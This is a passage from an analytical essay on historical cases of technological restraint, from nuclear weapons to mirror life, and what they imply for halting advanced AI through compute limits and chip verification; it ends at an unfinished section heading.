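Many of the delays on Maas's list had nothing to do with caution. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, apparently because nobody had noticed an easy improvement. English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons programme and the first Soviet long-range missiles. Neural networks may have lost decades because early money and attention went to a rival approach to AI.

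In other cases, people abandoned a technology deliberately. The United States gave up nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several space-based missile defences because of worries about risk and treaty commitments. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era. Danger and cost ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft, and conflicts of interest within the French elite ended work on a hovertrain.

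Three of the Cold War cases show that technologies go unbuilt for very different reasons. Edward Teller, one of the physicists behind the American hydrogen bomb, planned a ten-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered deadly radioactive dust, although diplomats never agreed on a treaty against them. In 1970 the Soviet leadership refused to pay for the full version of OGAS, a national computer network that the scientist Viktor Glushkov wanted for running the planned economy. Ministries had been fighting over who would control it, and the country went without the network as a side effect of officials protecting their own power.

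Maas finds only a few cases that involved treaties, public pressure, reputation or real concern about risk. The survey is therefore much stronger evidence that people can leave a technology unbuilt than that moral argument can persuade them to.

### The countries that did not build the bomb

Nuclear weapons are the most important case because both sides cite them. Mechanize's founders treat them as proof that nobody gives up a decisive technology without a substitute. But President John F. Kennedy predicted that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have them by the 1970s, and only ten have ever had them, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND. Dozens more could have built or acquired them, and South Africa dismantled the small arsenal it had built.

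Maas estimates that countries started or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. If ten of them produced a weapon, then between two thirds and three quarters did not. Some of the rest were little more than discussions, so the proportion of serious programmes that stopped is probably lower.

Sweden's nuclear weapons programme began in the 1940s, and by the late 1950s the country could build a bomb. The government formally gave up the programme in 1968. A small arsenal would have deterred the Soviet Union only a little and might have drawn Sweden into a war, and the governing Social Democrats wanted the money for the welfare state. Public opinion also shifted, from majority support in the 1950s to widespread opposition in the 1960s. Dafoe's theory of military competition would predict that a rich, technically advanced country so close to the Soviet Union would build a bomb.

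Other countries stopped for reasons that fit the determinists' view better. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure and with American protection. An ally's arsenal is a kind of substitute for one's own, and pressure from a stronger state is very different from self-restraint, but neither country built the weapons.

International agreement helped, though the first attempt failed. Under the American Baruch Plan of 1946, every country would have handed its dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, explains that the plan failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to make America's lead permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did better because by then each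 superpower could destroy the other, and both gained by keeping the weapons from everyone else. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, China will reject any AI agreement that freezes an American lead, however good the safety arguments for it.

Non-proliferation is weaker evidence about machines that surpass humans, because it limited how many countries built the bomb but did not stop the bomb from being built. Ten nuclear powers are a success by Kennedy's standard, but one builder of an uncontrollable superintelligence would be enough for a catastrophe. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that restraint may not carry over to a superintelligent machine, which, unlike a missile, might act without anyone deciding to use it.

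### Valuable technologies that people held back

The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which restraint cost a great deal of money. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarizes three that its researcher Jeffrey Heninger had studied.

The largest example of an unbuilt technology is solar geoengineering, in which aircraft or balloons would spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. AI Impacts estimates the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion, roughly a thousandfold return. No government has done it, and for decades hardly anyone researched it. Climate scientists treated the subject as taboo, and campaigners opposed even small experiments. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned a test flight over northern Sweden that would have released no particles. The Saami Council,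 which represents the region's indigenous people, objected along with Swedish environmental groups, and the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold.

Nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, partly because its opponents, who often cite this lack of evidence, have stopped the experiments that might provide it. They have not stopped everyone, however. In 2022 Make Sunsets, a small American start-up, got round a norm that had held back universities and released particles from balloons in Mexico. Each flight used less than ten grams of sulphur, and the Mexican government responded by moving to ban such experiments.

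Law and regulation held back nuclear power more than taboo did. Italy banned it outright. In the United States, according to AI Impacts, safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Having fewer reactors costs some countries tens of billions of dollars a year and leaves them with dirtier air, which kills thousands of people.

Heninger's other case is the human challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. The first one for covid took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route, because ethics boards have long been wary of the method. AI Impacts suggests that regulators can resist such large benefits because they take the blame if they approve something harmful, but get little credit for approving something good and little blame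 for blocking it.

AI Impacts acknowledges the main weakness of all three cases, which is that society would have gained a great deal but it is unclear who would have profited. Cleaner air benefits millions of people a little, and power companies can't charge them for it. Pfizer might have sold about as many vaccines if it had started a month earlier. Any one decision-maker may have passed up something closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. AI companies can charge for their product directly, so they have more reason to press on than a power company or a government considering geoengineering did.

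### Why unbuilt technologies are easy to forget

Even if restraint is this common, many intelligent people think it never happens. Maas attributes this to the way people learn about the past. People remember the weapons that countries built and the arms treaties that failed, but weapons that committees rejected are barely recorded, if at all. Some abandoned technologies have left so little trace that nobody today realises they were ever an option.

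A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that societies seriously considered 100 tempting technologies, built 60 and abandoned 40, and that historians have records of nine in ten of the built technologies but only one in ten of the abandoned ones. They would then know of 54 built technologies and 4 abandoned ones. From these records they would conclude that societies abandon about 7 per cent of the tempting technologies they consider, when the true figure is 40 per cent.

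Nobody knows the real proportions, so this can't show how common restraint is, but it does undermine the determinists' habit of listing famous inventions and asking for exceptions. The same caution applies to Maas's survey, because anyone who looks for abandoned technologies will find them, including many that were never tempting. A fair test would take proposals from records made at the time, such as old military planning papers, and count how many were built, which Maas's survey does not do.

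### Restraint or a bad investment?

A determinist can reply that most of these projects were bad ideas, so dropping them took little or no restraint. Project West Ford, an American scheme to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit, lost its purpose once communications satellites worked. Teller's bomb would have added little to an arsenal that could already destroy any city.

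Maas accepts that people dropped some projects because they seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant, but warns against assuming this of all of them. After a government turns a technology down, people can easily conclude that it could never have worked, and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. Drago complained about the same after-the-fact reasoning.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition. It looks for cases where somebody "might have expected to capture substantial value" from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. By this definition OGAS doesn't count, because the officials who blocked it were looking after themselves. Even Sweden's decision not to build a bomb is a doubtful case, since much of the worry was about harm to Sweden. The definition is useful for studying conscience but too narrow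 for deciding whether a technology can stay unbuilt, because fear and self-interest can stop a project just as well.

The main thing to establish is whether the technology would have gone ahead without the obstacle, such as a ban or a taboo. One way is to compare neighbouring countries. France built many nuclear power stations while Italy banned them, so the technology worked and Italian politics made much of the difference. Another is to look at what happens when the obstacle weakens. AI Impacts reports that after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. The taboo had evidently been stopping scientists who thought the subject worth studying.

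It can be hard to tell why a technology was abandoned, as the electric car shows. It was as popular as the petrol car in America in the 1900s and then declined. Maas attributes the decline to taste, saying buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring. Dafoe's explanation, that the batteries of the time were not good enough, seems more likely. Batteries have improved enormously since 1990, and electric cars have come back.

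Restraint can also make a technology unprofitable. The cost of most technologies falls by a roughly constant fraction each time the total amount built doubles. If the fraction is 20 per cent, five doublings cut the cost to about a third of its original level (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A country that stops after one doubling still faces 80 per cent of the original cost. AI Impacts thinks something like this happened to nuclear power. Costs were falling in the usual way until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition cut the number of new plants, and engineers lost the chance to learn how to build them cheaply. Someone who looks only at today's prices will miss the effect of this restraint and conclude that nuclear power failed in the market.

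### Checking AI against the conditions

Maas links three features to cases in which a country or institution held back on its own: developing the technology was a long and uncertain process with nothing profitable to sell before the end, a single institution firmly controlled the work, and the public disliked the idea. In 2022, Maas thought all three were absent or weaker for AI.

AI clearly fails the first condition. A nuclear-powered bomber is useless until it flies, but AI developers can sell each model while they work on the next. Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI by 2023. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) supports a halt and proposes an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal means to shut down dangerous AI projects everywhere. But even it acknowledges that the technologies in comparable cases often had only modest short-term benefits, while AI will probably be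 extremely useful to businesses and armies before progress must stop.

AI does not have a single owner either, so no one committee could stop it as one could stop OGAS. But it has far fewer leading developers than most commercial technologies do, which makes it an intermediate case.

Public aversion is the condition most likely to change. People may come to rely on AI assistants and companions and resent any limit on them, or they may turn against AI if it takes their jobs. Dislike of AI would not be enough, because someone would still have to turn it into rules that bind developers.

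Agreements between countries also face obstacles. According to Hatz, critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons most often object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the research, and that experts disagree about the danger. AI Impacts adds that a half-built reactor is easy to recognise, while a data centre training an AI model may look the same as one updating a search engine.

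These differences matter less if the hardware is scarce. Vermeer compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found physical things much easier to control than information. Vermeer concludes that rules like those for nuclear technology could suit AI if it is very dangerous, requires a lot of resources to build and depends on equipment that inspectors can monitor. Such rules will not work if anyone can build it cheaply.

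### Few builders and scarce chips

"Technology happens because it is possible," Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2019, deliberately echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) answers that this is a strange thing to say of a technology that so few people can build, and asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" No one could build a superintelligence alone. Borretti counts two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, which must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move it slightly forward. Researchers move between them and Google DeepMind and take their methods with them. Only the United States and China are in the race, whereas even North Korea managed to build a nuclear weapon.

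Borretti also argues that claims of inevitability should specify a time frame. Human extinction is inevitable eventually, but that is no reason to bring it about today. Borretti denies that superintelligence is inevitable within ten years.

Borretti is right that rich countries stifle valuable things, such as housing, with regulation, so they could presumably regulate something much more dangerous. But governments that restrict AI have to worry that China will build it instead, which is not a concern when they restrict housing. Borretti also thinks that AI companies have little political power to resist regulation, but this is hard to reconcile with the money they control and their lobbying against current proposals.

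On China, Borretti argues that if Americans can see that superintelligence would be a catastrophe, so can the Chinese, and neither government wants to destroy itself. This is a better argument than it may look, because it changes the kind of game the two countries are playing. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose instead that a government values winning the race at +10, losing it at −10, a tie or no race at 0, and a catastrophe at −100, and that any race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*. If its rival holds back, racing alone is worth

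10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10 − 110*p*,

which is negative once *p* is above about 9 per cent. A government that thinks the danger is greater than that will hold back as long as its rival does. But if the rival races anyway, the danger is there in either case, and the government does better by racing too. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for many others. Each side wants to stop if it can be sure that the other has stopped, so both have to believe in the danger and both need a way to check.

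Inspectors could check compliance with a ban on superintelligence by tracking chips. A few factories make almost all of the world's advanced AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) bases its whole system of verification on this concentration. The proposed agreement would also forbid research into new ways of making chips that inspectors could not track, and would leave room to restrict other routes to superintelligence, such as brain-inspired AI. These clauses address Bostrom's worry that someone will reach a forbidden capability by a route nobody thought to ban.

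Satellite pictures give an idea of how few can compete. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye of the research group Epoch AI estimated the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres, which the technology company Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, worked out how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were there. They arrived at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

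Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they think American export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips, is in especially short supply. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

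This is good evidence that outsiders can slow a determined and wealthy competitor. It is not evidence that anyone has held back, because China is building as fast as it can and the United States is using the controls to stay ahead, though similar controls could also support a halt. China is behind but can still compete. Training a leading model takes between 10,000 and 100,000 advanced chips, and Horinger alone is within that range. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

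### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, asks how long governments will still be able to restrain it. (He is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) He starts from a plan under which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip from the factory, and restrict research that would make the limit useless. Each country would let others verify its compliance. People could keep using existing models.

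The plan targets training because training takes far more hardware than running a finished model, which needs only a few chips. A government that acts before anyone trains a dangerous model has to monitor large data centres. If it acts afterwards, it may have to monitor almost every small cluster of AI chips.

The spread of hardware is one threat to the plan. Most AI computing power is still in a few big data centres, but smugglers move chips across borders, and companies legally sell more of them to smaller countries every year. A state that expects a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Others might refuse to let inspectors into military sites. Even a small share of chips in hiding could be too large if it were enough for one secret training run. Developers are also getting better at *distributed training*, which spreads a run across many smaller sites, so the hidden chips need not be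 in one place.

A more stubborn problem is that training keeps getting more efficient. Estimates of how fast the computing needed for a given level of ability falls range from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 60. If a model needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, the time until *n* chips are enough is

log(100,000 / *n*) / log *r*.

| Chips needed to train today's 100,000-chip model | If the need falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 60-fold a year |
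|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 10.5 years | 2.8 years |

The table assumes that progress continues at the same rate and that each run takes the same amount of time. The last row is particularly doubtful, since a single chip might not have enough memory. But the range is alarming for anyone who relies on chips as a chokepoint. By the same calculation, a developer with a fourteenth of the leader's computing power would need 2.4 years at the slow rate, or about eight months at the fast one, before it could match what the leader can train today. Any fixed limit on computing will gradually stop working unless governments keep lowering it or restrict the research that undermines it.

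Restricting research is conceivable at present because few people can advance the frontier. Peter Barnett suggests that officials could keep track of them and interview them regularly about their work, and a government would find it hard to hide a secret project that recruited many of them. AI that can do the research itself would remove this advantage. Such a model, running on a modest number of chips, could keep finding more efficient methods, with no scientists for officials to interview. Automation would speed up the decline in the table while making research harder to police.

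Governments could recover from some of these losses. If companies gain too much political influence, voters can reduce it, and a state that refuses inspection can later accept it. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Collecting scattered chips would be difficult but perhaps possible. Peter Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse the spread of an efficient training method that everyone knows, or to eliminate a dangerous model that already exists. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that all of them are gone.

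Peter Barnett admits that no one can say when any of this would become irreversible, so he wants governments to act before they decide whether restraint is necessary. They could require new chips to report their location, steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning chips, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspection. He expects the costs to be fairly small, though companies that sell chips may disagree.

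## What moral argument can and cannot stop

Peter Barnett's plan for AI chips would work only if governments wanted to carry it out, and someone would first have to convince them. Moral argument is one way to do that, but its record is disputed. Maas found few technologies that were abandoned even partly because of public pressure or real concern about risk.

### How arguments fail

Philosophers usually accept that "ought" implies "can", which means nobody has a duty to do the impossible. In *The Triumph of Technology*, written in the late 1960s, the Turkish-American planner Hasan Ozbekhan complained that societies that admire their machines had reversed this principle. Once engineers can do something, he thought, doing it becomes a goal and then almost a duty, and nobody asks what it is for. He wanted "normative planning", in which a society first decides what kind of life it wants and then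 looks for the means. People can break the habit he described, but while it lasts, the burden of justification falls on those who object to a feasible technology, not on its builders.

Sceptics can also point out that philosophers disagree, so someone building a technology can usually find a respectable argument in favour of it. In 2015 the bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, opposed genetic changes that children would inherit, saying they would endanger the equal dignity of all human beings and "renew eugenics" (UN News, 2015). But a clinic could instead quote the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who had been arguing since 2001 that parents have a moral reason to choose the child likely to have the best life.

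People who are persuaded by a moral argument against a technology tend to leave the field, and others replace them. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to having a bomb, and the project went on without him. Suppose that 30 of the 100 researchers in a field accept an argument and resign, and their employers replace them with 30 people who have heard the argument and applied anyway. The field is then as large as before but has lost its doubters. Critics raise this worry about resignations from AI companies.

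Nor does an argument bind rivals abroad. Even a country that accepts it may carry on because it doubts that others will.

Moral argument is also hard to sustain because researchers are drawn to the problem itself. In 1949 Robert Oppenheimer and other government advisers recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds. Two years later Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, and Oppenheimer stopped objecting. He told a government hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in Joy (2000), felt the same attraction and called it "the glitter of nuclear weapons". If Oppenheimer's account is right, researchers' moral doubts are weakest when a breakthrough makes those doubts most important.

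People may also relax a limit once it begins to get in their way. Researchers readily accept a ban on something nobody can do yet, because it doesn't restrict their current work. By the time their work reaches the limit, they have careers, equipment and perhaps patients that depend on going past it. Sceptics cite the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, which scientists proposed to relax after they learned how to reach it.

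Lastly, the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive.

A simple model shows how much the dilemma might matter. Suppose that the chance that a society understands the harm rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 20 years, while the chance that it could still stop the technology falls steadily from 1 to 0. The chance of both in year *t* is

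(*t*/20) × (1 − *t*/20).

This chance is highest in year 10, at only 25 per cent. If people learned twice as fast, so that they fully understood the harm by year 10, the best chance would be 50 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why it helps to investigate dangers early. Collingridge recommended addressing the other half of the problem by choosing technologies that people can easily correct or reverse.

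### How arguments can work anyway

Defenders of moral argument can accept most of this, because these mechanisms mainly concern whether researchers can be persuaded. A research project also needs money, buildings, materials and permission, and often patients or customers. The people who provide these things may never have felt the technology's appeal.

Suppose that ten laboratories could do an experiment, and an argument has a 70 per cent chance of persuading each one to abstain. The chance that all ten abstain is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. Now suppose that the argument persuades none of the laboratories, but they all need approval from each of the same four gatekeepers, such as a national funder and a regulator. If the argument has only a 30 per cent chance of persuading each gatekeeper to refuse, the chance that all four approve is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. This much less persuasive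 argument therefore has about a 76 per cent chance of stopping the experiment, compared with 3 per cent in the first case.

This works only if the laboratories share their gatekeepers. If each had four of its own, there would be about a 94 per cent chance that at least one of the ten would get all its approvals. Laboratories are roughly in this position when they are in different countries, or when a rich company can pay for everything itself.

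Funding rules are the simplest way for a moral argument to change what researchers do. Someone persuades officials, the officials attach a condition to grants, and researchers who never accepted the argument comply because they need the money. Professional norms work through reputation. A scientist who breaks one may be unable to publish, hire or find collaborators. Law takes longer, but it can reach people who need neither grants nor colleagues' approval.

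The public can also refuse to buy a technology or allow it in their town. Joy noticed in 2000 that people were rejecting unlabelled genetically modified food, and the European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Moral objections can lead researchers to look for a less objectionable method, as they did in the dispute over stem cells from human embryos. This kind of restraint requires the least sacrifice, because people can get what they wanted in another way.

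None of this shows that the argument was a *moral* one. Research may stop because people think it wrong, because they fear it will hurt someone, or because hardly anyone wants the result. One way to tell these reasons apart is to imagine that the technology is perfectly safe, which would remove the fear of harm but not an objection based on dignity or equality. If few people would buy the technology even when it was safe and legal, people give up little by forgoing it. Fear for other people is also a moral reason, but people can share it without agreeing on any philosophy.

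### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, called to warn him that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 researchers could easily combine DNA from different species. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments until they understood the risks, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

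This *moratorium*, an agreed halt that is usually temporary, lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume under strict limits. Quartz describes how experts estimated the risk of each kind of experiment and matched the precautions to it. Official American guidelines followed in July 1976. Besides using sealed laboratories, biologists bred weakened bacteria that were very unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, which is a good example of a less objectionable method.

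The moratorium owed much to fear of accidents and very little to moral objection in the narrower sense. The meeting's organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. Stilgoe, in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, writes that the researchers feared both superbugs and regulation by politicians, and that the people whom the rules would govern had set the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, conclude that self-policing by experts is never enough to earn public trust.

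The public soon intervened in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a new laboratory for the work. In July 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents to study them. The residents were able to understand the evidence, and the following February the council let the work resume under somewhat stricter rules than the national ones.

Berg judged the guidelines "remarkably effective". No superbug appeared, but that would also be true if the experiments had been harmless all along. From 1978 the government gradually relaxed the guidelines, largely because tests had found less danger than Berg and his colleagues feared, though a sceptic may suspect it did so because the rules had begun to restrict research. People would also be less likely to accept rules that could never be relaxed.

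The guidelines also changed how people did the work. They slowed university teams that were trying to make human insulin in bacteria using natural human genes. The start-up Genentech and its academic partners built the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines did not cover, and succeeded first, in 1978.

Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* draws lessons from Asilomar for regulating AI. Quartz adds that a 2017 AI conference at the same place produced only principles, while AI needs industry-wide agreement on which research is hazardous. But the scientists who halted their research in 1974 mostly worked in universities, many with funding from the same government agency, and had nothing to sell yet. Their halt was also short, and they expected it to end. It shows that a profession can pause, but it is little evidence of whether one could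 give up something valuable for good.

### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. Religious leaders, philosophers and politicians immediately objected to cloning people. They argued that parents would be manufacturing a child to a design, and that the child would grow up being compared to an older genetic twin. Within days President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning. Dozens of countries later banned it, though the United States has never passed a federal ban.

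Members of Clinton's bioethics commission could not agree on the deeper objections to cloning a child, but they all agreed that it would be wrong for the time being because it was unsafe. Cloning one lamb had taken 277 reconstructed eggs. The safety argument let people with quite different philosophies support the same policy.

Disagreement did more damage at the United Nations, where almost every government opposed cloning babies. Some also wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for medical research, and others refused to sign a treaty with that ban. Diplomats gave up on a treaty, and in 2005 the General Assembly passed only a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. This is an example of the sceptic's first mechanism, even though the governments agreed on the main point.

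Almost thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned human exists. A company linked to the Raëlian religious movement announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced evidence. In January 2018, scientists in Shanghai reported the birth of two cloned monkeys, so the reason is probably not that primates are impossible to clone.

The most likely explanation is a mixture of fear and weak demand. Cloning becomes a business where customers want it and the law allows it. People pay tens of thousands of dollars to clone a dog, and breeders clone polo ponies. But few people want to raise a copy of themselves or someone else, and most infertile couples can use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) or donated eggs and sperm, which are cheaper and much safer.

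Mechanize's founders are therefore right that cloning is not a hard test. But weak demand can't be the whole explanation, because the Raëlians and a few fertility doctors openly wanted to try, and one rich, determined customer would have been enough. Bans and scientists' disgust kept most skilled people and reputable clinics away. Moral argument helped create both, though nobody can say how long they would have lasted if millions of parents had wanted cloning.

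### Heritable genome editing after He Jiankui

Editing an embryo's genes changes nearly every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, so the child's descendants can inherit the change. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made such editing much easier. At a summit in Washington in December 2015, scientists from several countries declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until the method was safe and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. That month the United States Congress barred the drug regulator from considering trials of the method, and renewed the ban in later budgets.

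In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable *CCR5*, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, though doctors already had safe ways to keep a father's HIV from infecting a baby. A third edited child was born the next year.

The case supports several of the sceptic's mechanisms. He Jiankui had spent hours discussing the ethics of embryo editing with William Hurlbut, an American bioethicist who opposed it, and went ahead anyway. Other scientists abroad knew or suspected what was happening, and some told He Jiankui that it was wrong, but none raised a public alarm. Opposition to such trials had also begun to soften. In February 2017 a committee of the American national academies concluded that they might be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions, and He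 Jiankui cited its report to support his own work. After he announced his experiment, the organisers of a second summit condemned it but, in the same statement, called for a path towards responsible trials.

The aftermath supports the defender better, because the scandal led China to write into law a moral argument that had failed to persuade He Jiankui. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and Rebrikov did not go ahead. The organisers of a third summit, in 2023, went back to calling heritable editing unacceptable for now.

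As far as is publicly known, the halt has lasted about eight years. Fear of harm explains much of it. Editing can damage other parts of the genome, or alter only some of an embryo's cells, and the person at risk cannot consent. The objections from dignity and equality apply even to perfectly safe editing, which might still let the rich buy advantages for their children.

There is also little medical demand for embryo editing. Nearly all couples who carry a genetic disease can use IVF and select an unaffected embryo. Only a few couples, such as two people who both have cystic fibrosis, would need editing to have a healthy, genetically related child. Demand for enhancement could be far larger if editing ever reliably made children healthier or cleverer. Several American start-ups announced plans in 2025 to develop embryo editing. If they succeed, their work will show how far the moral objection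 can limit editing once people no longer fear it.

### The call not to create mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life builds its proteins only from left-handed amino acids and its DNA only from right-handed sugars. *Mirror life* would be an organism built from the opposite forms. In theory it would work just as well, because reversed molecules fit one another as normal ones do.

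Researchers once saw making a mirror cell as an attractive challenge, and in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave a group of them several million dollars to try. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems and many of the viruses and other microbes that kill bacteria in the wild recognise bacteria by the shapes of their molecules. Mirror bacteria, whose molecules have the reverse shapes, might escape all of these defences and spread through people, animals, crops and soil. The 38 concluded that nobody should make such bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, according to JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024).

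Some of the scientists who signed had wanted to make mirror cells. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* says they included recipients of the 2019 grant. One of the 38, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and changed course after studying the risks in detail, GMWatch reports. These researchers were drawn to the problem, but an argument still persuaded them. They were also much harder to replace than Rotblat, because they led a very small field.

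Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted. By then, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement against making mirror life. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), several American funders ruled out paying for such work. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, and Ireland found no sign of a formal moratorium in February 2026.

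The American government went further later that year. Its new policy on dangerous research bars federal funding for mirror life, and scientists who break the rules can lose their grants and be ineligible for new ones for five years, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute over the policy. Extending the controls to privately funded research would need Congress's approval, and no government had yet banned mirror-life research by law. The policy has also alarmed scientists in other fields, which could weaken support for its restrictions on mirror life. It keeps 40 projects suspended, about half of them related to tuberculosis, and one biosecurity specialist thinks it is meant to frighten people away from infectious-disease research altogether.

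This is the clearest of the four cases in which argument changed researchers' plans, and it came very early. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) repeats an estimate that mirror life is still 10 to 30 years away. Scientists could predict the danger from chemistry and immunology before anyone could build the organism, so they partly escaped Collingridge's dilemma. They also needed hardly any moral philosophy, because people who disagree about dignity or embryos can agree that they don't want to die of an untreatable infection.

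The drawback of acting early is that the danger is still uncertain. The biochemist David Perrin thinks the warning is exaggerated. He told BBC Science Focus that some short mirror proteins provoke strong immune responses in animals, that several common antibiotics should still work, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, is offering grants for experiments on these questions that would not bring anyone closer to making a mirror cell. The taboo on geoengineering, by contrast, stopped experiments of this kind.

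Restraint has also required researchers to give up little so far. The biochemist Sebastian Oehm, another of the 38, explains that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, and that the reverse is true of mirror bacteria. Mirror proteins, for example, may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Researchers can therefore keep nearly everything they want and give up only the bacteria, which is far easier than giving up advanced AI.

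It is harder to decide where research should stop. A *ribosome* is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and it consists of more than 50 proteins and long strands of RNA. A mirror ribosome could make mirror drugs more cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell. Oehm wants the line set well short of the final danger, so that someone can cross it slightly without disaster, and warns that some possible lines "are being eroded right now". If a mirror ribosome turns out to be valuable, the agreement will be tested by whether people keep to it when that means giving up something useful.

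### Joy's proposal to relinquish

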